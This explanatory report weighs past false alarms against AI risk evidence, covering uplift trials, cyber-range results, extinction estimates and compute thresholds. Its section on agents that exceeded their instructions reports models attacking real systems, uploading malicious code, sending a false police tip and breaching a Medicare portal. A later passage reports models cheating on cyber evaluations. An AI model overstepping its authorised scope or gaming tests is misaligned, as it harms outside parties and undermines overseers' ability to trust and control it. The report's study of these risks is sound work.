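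The study's narrow search also affects its findings on costs. Hansen and Tickner report that their four false positives had mainly economic costs. They suggest that the effects of such errors may be short-lived, because regulators can catch over-regulation quickly, and may fall on relatively few people. China's one-child policy lasted 35 years and affected hundreds of millions of people. If population control counts as a false positive, some false positives are among the most harmful policies a government can adopt.

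### Was the year 2000 bug a false alarm?

The Y2K computer bug does not qualify as a false positive under the study's definition, because some of the date faults were real. Regulators probably did not "act" in the required sense either, since governments mostly repaired their own systems and urged others to do the same. The federal government accounted for $8.5 billion of the $100 billion that Americans spent. The risk was real, but that does not settle whether the world needed to spend $300 billion to $500 billion on it, the range of estimates that Slate reported in 2009.

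The best evidence that the danger was real comes from tests that organisations ran before making repairs. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes several. In 1997 the carmaker Chrysler set the clocks at one of its plants forward to 31 December 1999. The security system shut down and would not let anyone in or out. The food company Kraft tested 832 of the small computers that run its machinery. About 83 used dates, and roughly three of those, or 0.4 percent of the total, had faults. Kraft still considered every one of the computers critical, because a fault could stop a production line or spoil the food.

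Thomas led Deloitte's international Y2K consulting, so he had a professional interest in the problem. He nevertheless reports that many suppliers forced customers into unnecessary upgrades, and that some refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock.

The Y2K sceptic Quiggin argued that some countries spent too much, relying on the example of others, such as Italy, that prepared little and had no serious trouble. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem called the calm abroad "somewhat surprising". It suggested that foreign organisations had made more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised, and noted that most foreign fixes were temporary, with technicians setting the clocks back. If so, these countries were better prepared than Quiggin assumed. But setting the clocks back was also a cheap way to postpone the problem, which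 supports his argument about overspending.

Twenty-five years after the event, Quiggin wrote in *Y2K* that it was "safe to say this issue will never be resolved". In reply to readers, he agreed that the repairs had succeeded in large organisations whose critical systems needed correct dates. But he had also served on the board of a government body that mainly published reports and had no systems that depended on dates, yet the official advice extended to checking its microwave ovens. Y2K was therefore a real threat to some systems and a false alarm for many others.

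Phillimore and Davison, in *A precautionary tale*, see Y2K as an unexpected case of the precautionary principle. The companies and governments that championed precaution against Y2K routinely opposed it on environmental issues such as global warming. This suggests that support for precaution depends partly on who would suffer the harm, since a computer failure would have hit the companies themselves.

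### The selection problem

The population control and swine flu policies are famous because they went wrong. A list of such cases cannot show how often alarms fail, because it leaves out the warnings that were right. Some correct warnings also look like false alarms because governments acted on them and prevented the harm. Suppose governments act on 100 warnings, of which 60 are correct, and prevent the harm in 40 of those 60 cases. A critic might then count 80 false alarms, by adding the 40 cases where the harm was prevented to the 40 where the warning was wrong.

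The same problem affects lists of ignored warnings. The European Environment Agency's 2001 volume contained only false negatives, so it could not show how often ignoring a warning turns out to be right.

A fair estimate of how often warnings prove false would start from warnings selected without regard to how they turned out. *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) mentions a comparison of 100 risks in the European Union and the United States, which found that neither was consistently more precautionary. But that comparison measured how the two regulated, not whether the warnings were correct. Nobody appears to have produced such an estimate for warnings about new technologies.

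Even a reliable estimate of how often past warnings were false would not be enough to decide what to do about AI, because the decision also depends on how much precautions cost and how much loss they avert. For example, suppose nine out of ten warnings are false, and responding to each one costs $1 billion. If the response averts a $20 billion loss in the tenth case, a government that acts on all ten warnings spends $10 billion and saves $20 billion, for a net gain of $10 billion.

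Past false alarms are more useful for judging policies than for estimating danger. They show the losses particular measures caused, how long officials kept them after the evidence had changed, and whether a milder measure was available. These findings do not depend on knowing what share of alarms is false, but they still need some caution because historians study the worst policies most.

### Tobacco, fossil fuels and the California report

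People who worry about acting too late cite a different set of cases. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the most advanced AI models, and asked a group of academics to advise the state. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) draws its main lessons from tobacco, the energy industry and the early internet.

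By 1954 an American Cancer Society study had found a death rate 52 percent higher among smokers. Tobacco companies had confirmed the danger in their own research but paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first US cigarette warning, in 1966, stated only that the product "may be hazardous". In 1998 four companies settled with US states and territories, agreeing to pay $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

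The energy industry also knew more than it told the public. In 1968 a report for the American Petroleum Institute, the US oil industry's trade group, linked carbon dioxide from fossil fuels to rising temperatures, melting ice and higher seas. ExxonMobil's scientists later projected warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues argue that independent assessment could have given governments this evidence earlier.

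Tobacco is a weak precedent for acting before harm appears, because smokers were already dying and the companies hid what they knew. It mainly supports rules that make companies disclose their research. Climate change is closer to the AI debate, since scientists used models to predict damage before anyone could clearly observe it. But independent researchers had used well-understood physics to reach similar projections. World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth*, had no such support for its assumptions about technology. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe do not yet rest on an agreed model either.

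The third case concerns computer security. In 1988 a graduate student's program, the Morris worm, spread out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of all machines on the internet within a day. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the United States missed its chance to build security into the internet early. They are right, but in the 1990s the government itself restricted exports of encryption that would have made the internet safer. The case supports acting early, but early action can also lock in the wrong policy.

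The report adds pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts as successes. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the United States required belts in new cars from 1968, despite opposition from the car industry. Seat belts have since saved more than 8,900 lives a year.

None of the report's cases is a false alarm. Bommasani and colleagues deliberately concentrated on moments when regulation could have changed the outcome. That is a sensible way to learn how regulation helps, but it leaves out cases in which regulation did harm, so their history has the opposite bias to Lewis's. They do say that they don't mean to suggest AI companies share the motives of the tobacco and oil companies.

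### How much evidence AI policy needs

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a conclusion similar to Lewis's with a better argument. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to change society over decades because organisations adopt new tools slowly. That would leave time to deal with dangers where people use AI, without drastic limits on its development. Their argument relies on how technologies spread rather than on a list of failed panics, so the selection problem affects it less. The argument would fail if AI could do great damage before most organisations had adopted it.

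In an earlier book, *AI Snake Oil* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor call it meaningless to estimate the risk from AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks. They write, "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions." If they are right, Lewis's list of past panics cannot calibrate such estimates.

Narayanan also co-wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) with sixteen others, led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford. The paper argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" policy. It asked for research on marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. It also called for testing, incident reporting and a registry, but did not specify what role regulators should play in them.

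Casper and colleagues answer that the existing evidence is biased and that waiting for more may not correct it. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023. Harms that are hard to measure also get less study than those that are easy to measure. A good record can mislead too. The space shuttle Challenger's nine successful flights contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings before the 1986 disaster.

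They add that industries have often asked for more evidence in order to delay regulation. They quote S. J. Green, a former research head at British American Tobacco who later broke with the company: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". They also point out that five of the seventeen authors, including a Meta vice president and co-founders of AI companies, had company ties that the 2024 article did not originally mention.

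The undisclosed ties are a fair complaint, but they do not show that the proposed standard is wrong. Green's "always" is too strong. For example, an answer to Russell Alexander's question about when to stockpile the swine flu vaccine would have improved the 1976 programme. Missing evidence does not always mean that a danger is being hidden. Companies have reasons to hide failures, but researchers who study AI risks have an incentive to publish alarming results.

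The two sides are closer than their rhetoric suggests. Casper and colleagues would start with process regulation, such as registration, risk assessments and whistleblower protection, rather than substantive limits. The California report, which shares five authors with the 2024 article, also recommends disclosure and incident reporting. It counts simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, along with observed harm.

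One objection to such rules is that the information they collect may lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that any stricter rules would follow because the evidence had persuaded policymakers. The history of select agents partly supports this reply, because the anthrax attacks, rather than the earlier registry, led to the stricter law of 2002. A registry may still make stricter rules easier to adopt.

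The remaining disagreement is about how much evidence should justify a limit. Garnett and Parsons describe a lower bound, below which a fear is mere speculation, and an upper bound, above which officials can carry out an ordinary risk assessment. Precaution applies between the two, but nobody has agreed where either lies. Garnett and Parsons examined 15 pieces of EU legislation and court decisions and found that lawmakers had applied the European Commission's guidance on precaution inconsistently. The courts had been more consistent in asking for plausible evidence of a hazard.

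### Does AI differ in kind?

An AI system that escaped human control, or helped someone kill millions of people, could do damage that no later policy would undo. That possibility makes waiting more dangerous and lowers the probability at which a protective measure is worth taking, but it does not make the disaster more likely. Ehrlich also described a catastrophe that would soon be unavoidable. Policies can do irreversible damage too, as China's missing girls show. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to compare the worst effects of both action and inaction, but it does not justify ignoring past overreactions.

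Speed is a more distinctive feature of AI. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the United States had time for a long debate about seat belts but has only a fraction of that time for AI. Their June 2025 report listed programming projects that take several days among the things AI models could not do on their own. By December 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If a government waits years for settled evidence, that evidence may describe systems nobody uses any longer. But rules go out of date just as quickly. The export limits on computers were out of date within four years, and AI is changing faster than computers did then.

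Bommasani and colleagues also argue that individuals cannot opt out of AI's effects on society, whereas they can reduce their own risk by wearing a seat belt. This distinguishes AI from consumer products but not from pandemics or nuclear war, and governments have both underestimated and overestimated dangers of that kind.

Unusually, many of the warnings about AI come from the companies building it, whereas tobacco and oil companies denied the dangers of their products. This openness counts in favour of taking the warnings seriously, but experts who warn about their own work can be wrong. The biologists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 set back their own work, and the accidents they feared proved much less likely than they had thought.

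Warnings can also benefit the people who give them. Y2K consultants sold the remedy for the problem they described, and Lewis complains in a CSIS publication that companies have learned to use predictions of doom to attract attention. An AI company might also welcome rules that its smaller rivals could not afford to follow. A company's warning is more credible when the company accepts a burden because of it. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

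A warning is also easier to trust if outsiders can check it. Nobody can test a chief executive's prediction of human extinction, but other researchers can repeat an experiment that measures whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon.

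## What has been measured about the dangers of AI, 2019 to 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of plausible prose, but withheld the full version. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published a small version immediately and larger ones in May and August. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), this staged release left time between versions to study the risks and benefits.

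*How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that by August 2019 OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions of GPT-2 already available, and that it knew of five groups that had rebuilt the full model. Two graduate students at Brown University, neither with a background in language modelling, rebuilt it that month. By the time OpenAI released the full model in November, other developers had published larger ones. OpenAI had kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

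The threat estimate for GPT-2 was too high. The mistake did little harm because researchers went without one model for about nine months, and because OpenAI had planned points at which to reconsider, which the 1976 swine flu programme lacked. But the delay also gave very little protection, because other people could build a copy.

Later models made the original fear more realistic. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had shut down five covert influence operations, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had used its models to write or translate posts. It saw no sign that the models had meaningfully enlarged the operations' audiences. These operations are evidence of attempted misuse. Tests of what a model can do provide evidence of capability, and losses that AI helped to cause provide evidence of harm. For most of the dangers people worry about, there is far more evidence of capability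 than of harm.

### Biological weapons

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the US Senate that within two to three years AI might fill the gaps in knowledge that stop most people from carrying out a large biological attack. Researchers have tested this idea with uplift studies, in which they randomly assign volunteers to two groups, one with the internet and the other with the internet and an AI model. Both groups attempt the same task, and graders score the results without knowing who had the model. The uplift is the difference between the groups' scores. Because random assignment makes the groups similar on average, the internet-only group provides an estimate of what would have happened without the model, which the historical cases lack. The task has to be a safe substitute, such as a written plan or laboratory work with harmless materials.

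Two studies published in January 2024 found that language models gave people little help with planning biological attacks. The RAND Corporation had about fifteen small teams plan an attack on paper, some with a language model and some without. Experts judged the plans and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups, meaning that chance could explain any difference. OpenAI tested 50 people with doctorates in biology and 50 students on written tasks. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies were too small to rule out a moderate effect.

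Later models gave people more help in written tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes a small trial in which people with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent on a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, compared with 25 percent for people with only the internet. In May 2025, Anthropic added safeguards to the model as a precaution, including tighter security against theft and measures against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT Agent two months later, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies were still applying such safeguards to new flagship models in early 2026.

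The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that novices with a model were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a workable procedure for recreating a virus. But the procedure must still be carried out in a laboratory, where Aum Shinrikyo failed despite having trained scientists.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of its kind to test practical skill. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff gave them goals but no instructions. Seventy-seven participants could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety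 filters, and 76 had only the internet. The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks, which four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) achieved.

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8 percent of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants struggled to get correct genetic sequences from the models, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

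The trial was too small for so hard a task. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. With so few people finishing, a real improvement from 6.6 to about 12 percent would have reached statistical significance only 36 percent of the time. The result is strong evidence against a very large effect on novices but weak evidence against a moderate one. The experts and experienced forecasters who had predicted rates of 12 and 27 percent overestimated both how many people would succeed and how much AI would help.

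Amodei's warning therefore overestimated the danger from novices using the models of mid-2025, the start of the period he named. The trial cannot settle whether the warning holds for the much stronger models of late 2026. A null result puts an upper limit on the likely uplift from the models tested and weaker ones, for similar users and tasks. The next model may help people past the obstacle that stopped them, such as wrong genetic sequences. Repeating the trial with each generation of models would be more informative because it would show a trend.

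Results for novices are also weak evidence about people with some training, who are better at spotting a model's mistakes. The laboratory supplied equipment and materials that an attacker would have to find. The Decoder mentions a study of terrorist groups that bypassed commercial chatbots' safeguards to plan attacks. No biological attack carried out with AI's help is publicly known.

### Cyberattacks

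AISI measures hacking ability partly by time horizon, the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given reliability, measured by how long they would take a human expert. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes at 80 percent reliability. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months. A few months later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the new models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded the faster trend.

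Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes almost five doublings, which would have taken more than three years at the November rate and about two years at the February rate. By May 2026, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. The institute's estimates of the pace of progress were clearly too low, although the comparison is rough because there were only six tasks and Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model of its time.

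The institute also builds cyber ranges, simulated company networks in which a model must link many steps into a complete attack. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security than the earlier ones and no planted way in. The Zero Energy results below come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), which gives the number of runs.

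| Range | Reported | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

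GPT-6.2 Astra completed the UK's hardest cybersecurity test, a cyber range, in about five hours, at a median cost of $168. AISI had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. An infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. On a real network, some attacks would set off alarms and staff would stop them. The result is therefore strong evidence of capability, but it does not measure how often attacks would succeed against a company that is watching for intruders. Even without that measurement, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their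 resilience immediately, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

In the security company Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk and strengthened its safeguards. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around these safeguards, the model refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker whose request is refused can try again, though OpenAI also monitors accounts it considers risky.

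There is also evidence that misuse of AI has caused some harm. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. No one knows how much AI has added to the total damage from hacking, because victims often cannot tell which tools an intruder used.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

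Until recently, warnings that AI systems would do things nobody had authorised relied mainly on theory and simulations. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside computers during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

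Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts and identified four cases, all from tests built by the same partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, one model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, another attacked outside systems, and a third attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Anthropic notified those affected.

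Four cases in 481 million transcripts is a poor measure of the risk, because most of those conversations gave the model no opportunity to attack anything. Anthropic stressed that the models kept to the exercise, did not hide what they had done and in some cases tried to stop, and it thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But when its researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, so its false belief that it was in a simulation does not fully explain what it did.

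Other incidents were unrelated to hacking exercises. In July a Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, where it was marked as spam. OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026). In the most serious one for a government, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not hear of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

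The British government's testing also created risk. AISI disclosed in an incident report that agents in one of its own routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

The warning that agents would sometimes overstep their instructions was correct. The known harm has been small, and the evidence comes mostly from companies that choose what to publish. None of the incidents tests the much larger claim that people could permanently lose control of AI, but they show that a capable model can act against outsiders without being asked, which makes that claim harder to dismiss as pure speculation.

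It is also unclear whether the problem is shrinking. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. In AISI's simulations, however, GPT-6 Astra tampered with software that others depend on, without permission, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both findings may be right, since a model can behave better on average but misbehave more often in one particular way.

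### How fast a measurement goes out of date

If the time horizon for hacking tasks doubles every 4.7 months, a six-month-old result comes from tests of models with about 40 percent of the current horizon. Hong and colleagues published their laboratory trial six months after it ended, which is quick for a study of that size. Two of the three companies released new models during the trial, and the researchers gave these to the participants.

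A test in which a model fails to complete an attack goes out of date faster than one in which it succeeds, because later models can usually repeat a success, while the next release may overcome a failure. Results can also change between versions of the same model. Mythos Preview first solved the Cooling Tower range when AISI received a newer version of it. Results also depend on how much computing a model is allowed. For its time horizon estimates, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, to keep results comparable over time. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

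A test may also stop measuring what its designers intended. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer may get credit for a skill it lacks, so evaluators have to check how it got the answer as well as its score.

Safeguards on closed models help only until open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, reach the same abilities. AISI found in 2026 that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautions that open models may not match the more recent jumps in closed models' abilities as quickly. If they do, defenders have perhaps half a year between the first test that reveals a dangerous ability and the time attackers can use it without a company's filters.

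### Estimates of extinction risk

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports that a colleague had just resigned over similar concerns. Chivers' *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, another well-known safety researcher, warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

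*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects higher estimates from other researchers. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, lists those of prominent figures and describes a forecasting tournament from 2022, in which 169 people estimated threats to humanity. The figures differ enormously, and so do the periods and conditions attached to them:

| Who | Estimate | Period or condition |
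|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10 percent | Within a decade |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50 percent | None given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70 percent | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10 to 25 percent | None given |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, author | Over 95 percent | None given |
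| Specialists in existential risk, 2022 (median) | 4.75 percent | By 2100 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | 0.38 percent | By 2100 |

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Their median forecast was about a twelfth of the specialists', and months of discussion during the tournament did little to bring the two groups' forecasts closer.

The largest survey on the risk of extinction from AI dates from 2023 and reached 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the result for one version of the question, which 1,321 of them answered. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5 percent. The mean was higher, at 16.2 percent, because a minority gave very high numbers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median was 5 percent for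 three of the four versions and 10 percent for the fourth.

Critics doubt what such answers mean. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports very different results from asking more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The surveys do not contradict each other, because someone can worry most about disinformation and still think there is a 5 percent chance of extinction.

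Estimates of smaller disasters are also hard to reconcile. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by 2030 if current practices continued. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85 percent. Yet in a mid-2026 survey described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave only a 62 percent chance of an AI-driven event that killed 50 people or caused $100 billion in damage by 2050, even though the death threshold was much lower and the period much longer. Many of the 24 risks overlap, and some, such as inequality, are not single events. Even so, the gap suggests that experts' estimates depend heavily on how the question is asked.

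Shendruk calls these estimates hunches with a percent sign because, as Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, there are no past data to check them against. The lack of data does not show that the risk is small, since nobody would be left to record an extinction, and it weakens an estimate of 0.38 percent as much as one of 50 percent. Shendruk would prefer more attention to present harms, which people can count. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, lists over 1,600 alleged harms and near misses, though its totals depend partly on how many cases people submit.

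Forecasters' predictions about the near future can be checked. Epoch AI, a research group, scored a survey's predictions about AI progress in 2025 and found that the median forecasts for research-related tests were largely accurate. Most of the survey's participants were worried about extremely bad outcomes. The superforecasters of 2022 did worse on some questions. They gave AI only a 2.3 percent chance of a gold medal-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one that year. Predicting test scores accurately is some evidence of understanding the technology, but it is poor evidence about extinction, which also depends on what AI systems would try to do and whether people could stop them.

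Waiting will not settle the matter either. Suppose one person puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent a decade, spread evenly, and another puts it at 0.1 percent. An observer who initially considers the two estimates equally likely should, after five years without a catastrophe, still give the first a 49 percent chance of being right. Williams's estimate is easier to test, since three uneventful years would reduce the same observer's confidence in it from 50 to about 23 percent. But it applies only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If either occurs, those three years would be almost no evidence about whether Williams was right.

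## Compute thresholds and compute monitoring, 2023 to 2026

Nobody can test a model before it exists, and experts' estimates of the risk from future models differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have therefore tied several rules to the amount of computation used to train a model, which they can measure. A compute threshold is the amount above which legal duties apply to the model or its developer.

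### What training compute measures

Training compute is the total number of operations that computers perform while training a model, usually counted in FLOP. For most language models it is roughly

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, the computers perform about two operations per parameter to predict it and about four more to work out how to improve the prediction. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

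Laws use training compute mostly for practical reasons. Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a developer can estimate it before training starts, and that a company renting out the computers can check it without learning the developer's secrets. The threshold is hard to evade because training with less compute normally produces a weaker model. More compute also costs more, so a high threshold spares small companies.

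A threshold of 10²⁶ operations affected few developers at first because few could afford training runs that large. The Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, or 40 percent of its theoretical peak. At that speed, 10²⁶ operations would take roughly 32,000 chips three months and cost about $140 million at a rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

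### The thresholds in law

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to tell the US government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to share the results of safety tests and explain how they protected the model from theft. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report it. Running at 40 percent of its peak speed, a cluster of that size could finish a 10²⁶-operation training run in 29 days.

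No publicly known model had reached 10²⁶ by then. The biological threshold was low enough to affect small companies, and in June 2024 the start-up EvolutionaryScale announced a protein model trained with about ten times that much compute. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department finished a rule that would have made the reports quarterly.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, but the developer can try to persuade the European Commission otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold for other reasons, such as its number of users. Developers of systemic-risk models must notify the Commission, test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and a year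 later the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

California's SB 1047 would have covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to be able to shut these models down and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, arguing that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting. As Casper and colleagues record, he wanted an approach "based on empirical evidence and science".

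Newsom's point about smaller models applies to any compute threshold, yet a year later he signed SB 53, which also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The main difference from the bill he vetoed is that SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, so a badly placed threshold does less damage. Most of its duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow the same definitions, and Illinois passed a similar law in 2026.

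### A first filter or a poor proxy

Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for what a model can do and an even cruder one for the risk it poses. They would use a threshold only to decide which models officials should examine, and then base the safeguards on tests of each model. Officials could require precautions for every model above the threshold, provided that developers could drop any that proved unnecessary.

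Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research arm, made the best-known case against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Llama 3 8B did better on common tests than Falcon 180B, a much larger model released seven months earlier, in September 2023. By the formula above, Llama 3 8B used only about a fifth as much compute. Developers can also improve a finished model by giving it tools or more time to reason, which adds nothing to its training compute. Hooker preferred thresholds that are updated as the field changes, for example to cover the top few percent of each year's models, combined with other signs of risk.

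Hooker's examples are strong evidence against restricting models based on compute alone. They matter less when compute is used only to select models for inspection, because such a filter can flag some harmless models as long as it misses few dangerous ones. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had overlooked this more modest role.

But their own advice about what to count is now outdated. They recommended counting only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, because later training usually added only about 1 percent more compute, and at most about 14 percent. Companies have since expanded reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Even in 2024, Heim and Koessler cited estimates that improvements after pretraining could be equivalent to a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute. California's law also counts later training.

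Casper and colleagues accept that compute is a poor proxy, but think it may be the only workable one until governments can test models well themselves. If the only duty is to register, a mistake leads to some unnecessary paperwork. This argument addresses harmless models that a threshold catches by accident, but not dangerous models that stay below it. They also want developers to document how much computing power they use, where it is and who provides it. Of the seven jurisdictions they compared in early 2025, only the EU had such a requirement in force, and only in part.

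### How fast a threshold loses its meaning

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If the amount required falls by a factor *a* each year, a model that once took *C*₀ operations will take

*C* = *C*₀ / *a*ᵗ

after *t* years. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that *a* is about six. An earlier study by Ho and others at Epoch AI found that the requirement halved about every eight months, which makes *a* about 2.8. The two rates have very different consequences for a model that originally took 10²⁶ operations:

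| Years later | Operations needed at a sixfold yearly gain | Operations needed if the requirement halves every eight months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |

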